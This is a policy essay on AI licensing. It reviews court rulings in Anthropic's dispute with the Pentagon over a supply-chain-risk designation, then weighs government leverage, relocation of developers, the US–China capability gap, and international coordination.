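In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only rationale for its three actions against Anthropic was a four-page memo written after two of them. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the Pentagon was using it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so opacity was no reason to single out Anthropic. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust", which it attributed partly to the company's hostility in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism without first giving it a fair hearing, though she accepted that the Pentagon could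 choose another supplier.

The Washington court found no link between Anthropic's public statements and the ban, since the Pentagon had kept working with the company through years of such statements. It treated the case as a contract dispute. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating the product even if Anthropic's motives were good, writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

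The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier's restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. But cancelling the contract would have removed most of that uncertainty, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move to another supplier. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the ruling would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked. The National Law Review article adds that the same reasoning could apply to a firm that can push software updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

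The Washington designation remains in force, but it covers only work for the Pentagon, not the whole federal government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

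### Would a licensing law limit such power?

The government had no licensing law for AI in 2026, yet it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and took two of the company's models offline in June. Leaving AI unlicensed therefore does not protect developers from political pressure. A licensing law could specify the grounds for refusing a license, require written reasons, and forbid officials to consider a company's political views or the contracts it declines.

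The two rulings suggest the wording of a licensing law would matter a great deal. The California judge could enforce the word "adversary", while the broader "any person" and "manipulate" left the Washington court little to enforce. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law associated with hostile suppliers may now reach American companies that merely restrict how the government uses their products. A licensing law that let officials refuse permission "in the interests of national security" would carry the same risk.

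A licensing power would also give officials more leverage over developers. Anthropic lost defence work because of the designation, but it could still sell to everyone else, and the Washington court noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. If Anthropic had needed a licence to operate, officials could have threatened to close it.

Officials might not even have to refuse a licence to put pressure on a company. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the agency that licenses American television stations, suggested that stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show that day and brought it back within a week. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that regulators may not coerce companies in order to punish speech, but that ruling came six years after the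 NRA sued. A company waiting for permission to release a model that will soon be obsolete may prefer to comply rather than sue.

An independent commission offers only partial protection. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said the president had given no cause.

A new licensing law could easily enlarge the government's power if it left all the existing powers in place. To limit that power, the law would have to give developers a quick decision from a judge and stop officials from using procurement and export rules as substitutes for a licence, though the Pentagon would still be free to buy from another supplier.

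### Would development move elsewhere?

If one country licenses AI developers, some of them might leave, or foreign rivals might overtake those that stay. Moving would not help a company that still wanted American customers, because a licensing requirement can apply to anyone who sells in the United States, as drug approval does. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found that environmental rules had little effect on where companies invested compared with other factors. A frontier developer would also need to find enough chips, electricity and skilled staff in the new country.

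Foreign competition is a stronger objection. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. These averages predate most of 2026's models and may understate the gap in dangerous abilities. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the models were furthest behind in software engineering and cyberattack tasks.

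The design of a licence determines how quickly it would use up a seven-month lead. Suppose every developer needs six months to build each new generation of models, and the regulator takes three months to review each one. If the American company can work on the next generation during the review, all its releases come three months late and its lead falls to four months and stays there. If it must wait for one licence before starting the next model, each generation takes nine months, so its third arrives after 27 months, two months behind its rival's.

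That calculation assumes that rivals progress independently, but some learn from the leaders. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. If rivals depend heavily on such copying, delaying an American release would delay them too, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on it.

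Developers could also avoid a licence for public release by keeping their best models private, which would make their work less visible even if it stayed in the country. A company licence that covers internal use prevents this, but officials still have to find developers that do not apply, and they cannot stop people from downloading open weights published abroad.

The main argument for international coordination is that no single country can solve this problem. Two governments might both prefer that they each license their developers, yet each might refuse to go first for fear of falling behind. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a similar fear about chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a manufacturer gained little by moving to one of them. An agreement on AI could likewise allow sales of advanced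 chips only to countries that license their developers, because few companies can make such chips.

Limits on frontier AI would require China and the United States to accept some verification, and each has reason to doubt the other's promises. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country had to give up anything it was known to want. Such limits would require both to give up much more. A country with a lead of several months can still hold a short review before others agree to one without losing that lead, provided its developers can keep working under secure conditions during the review.
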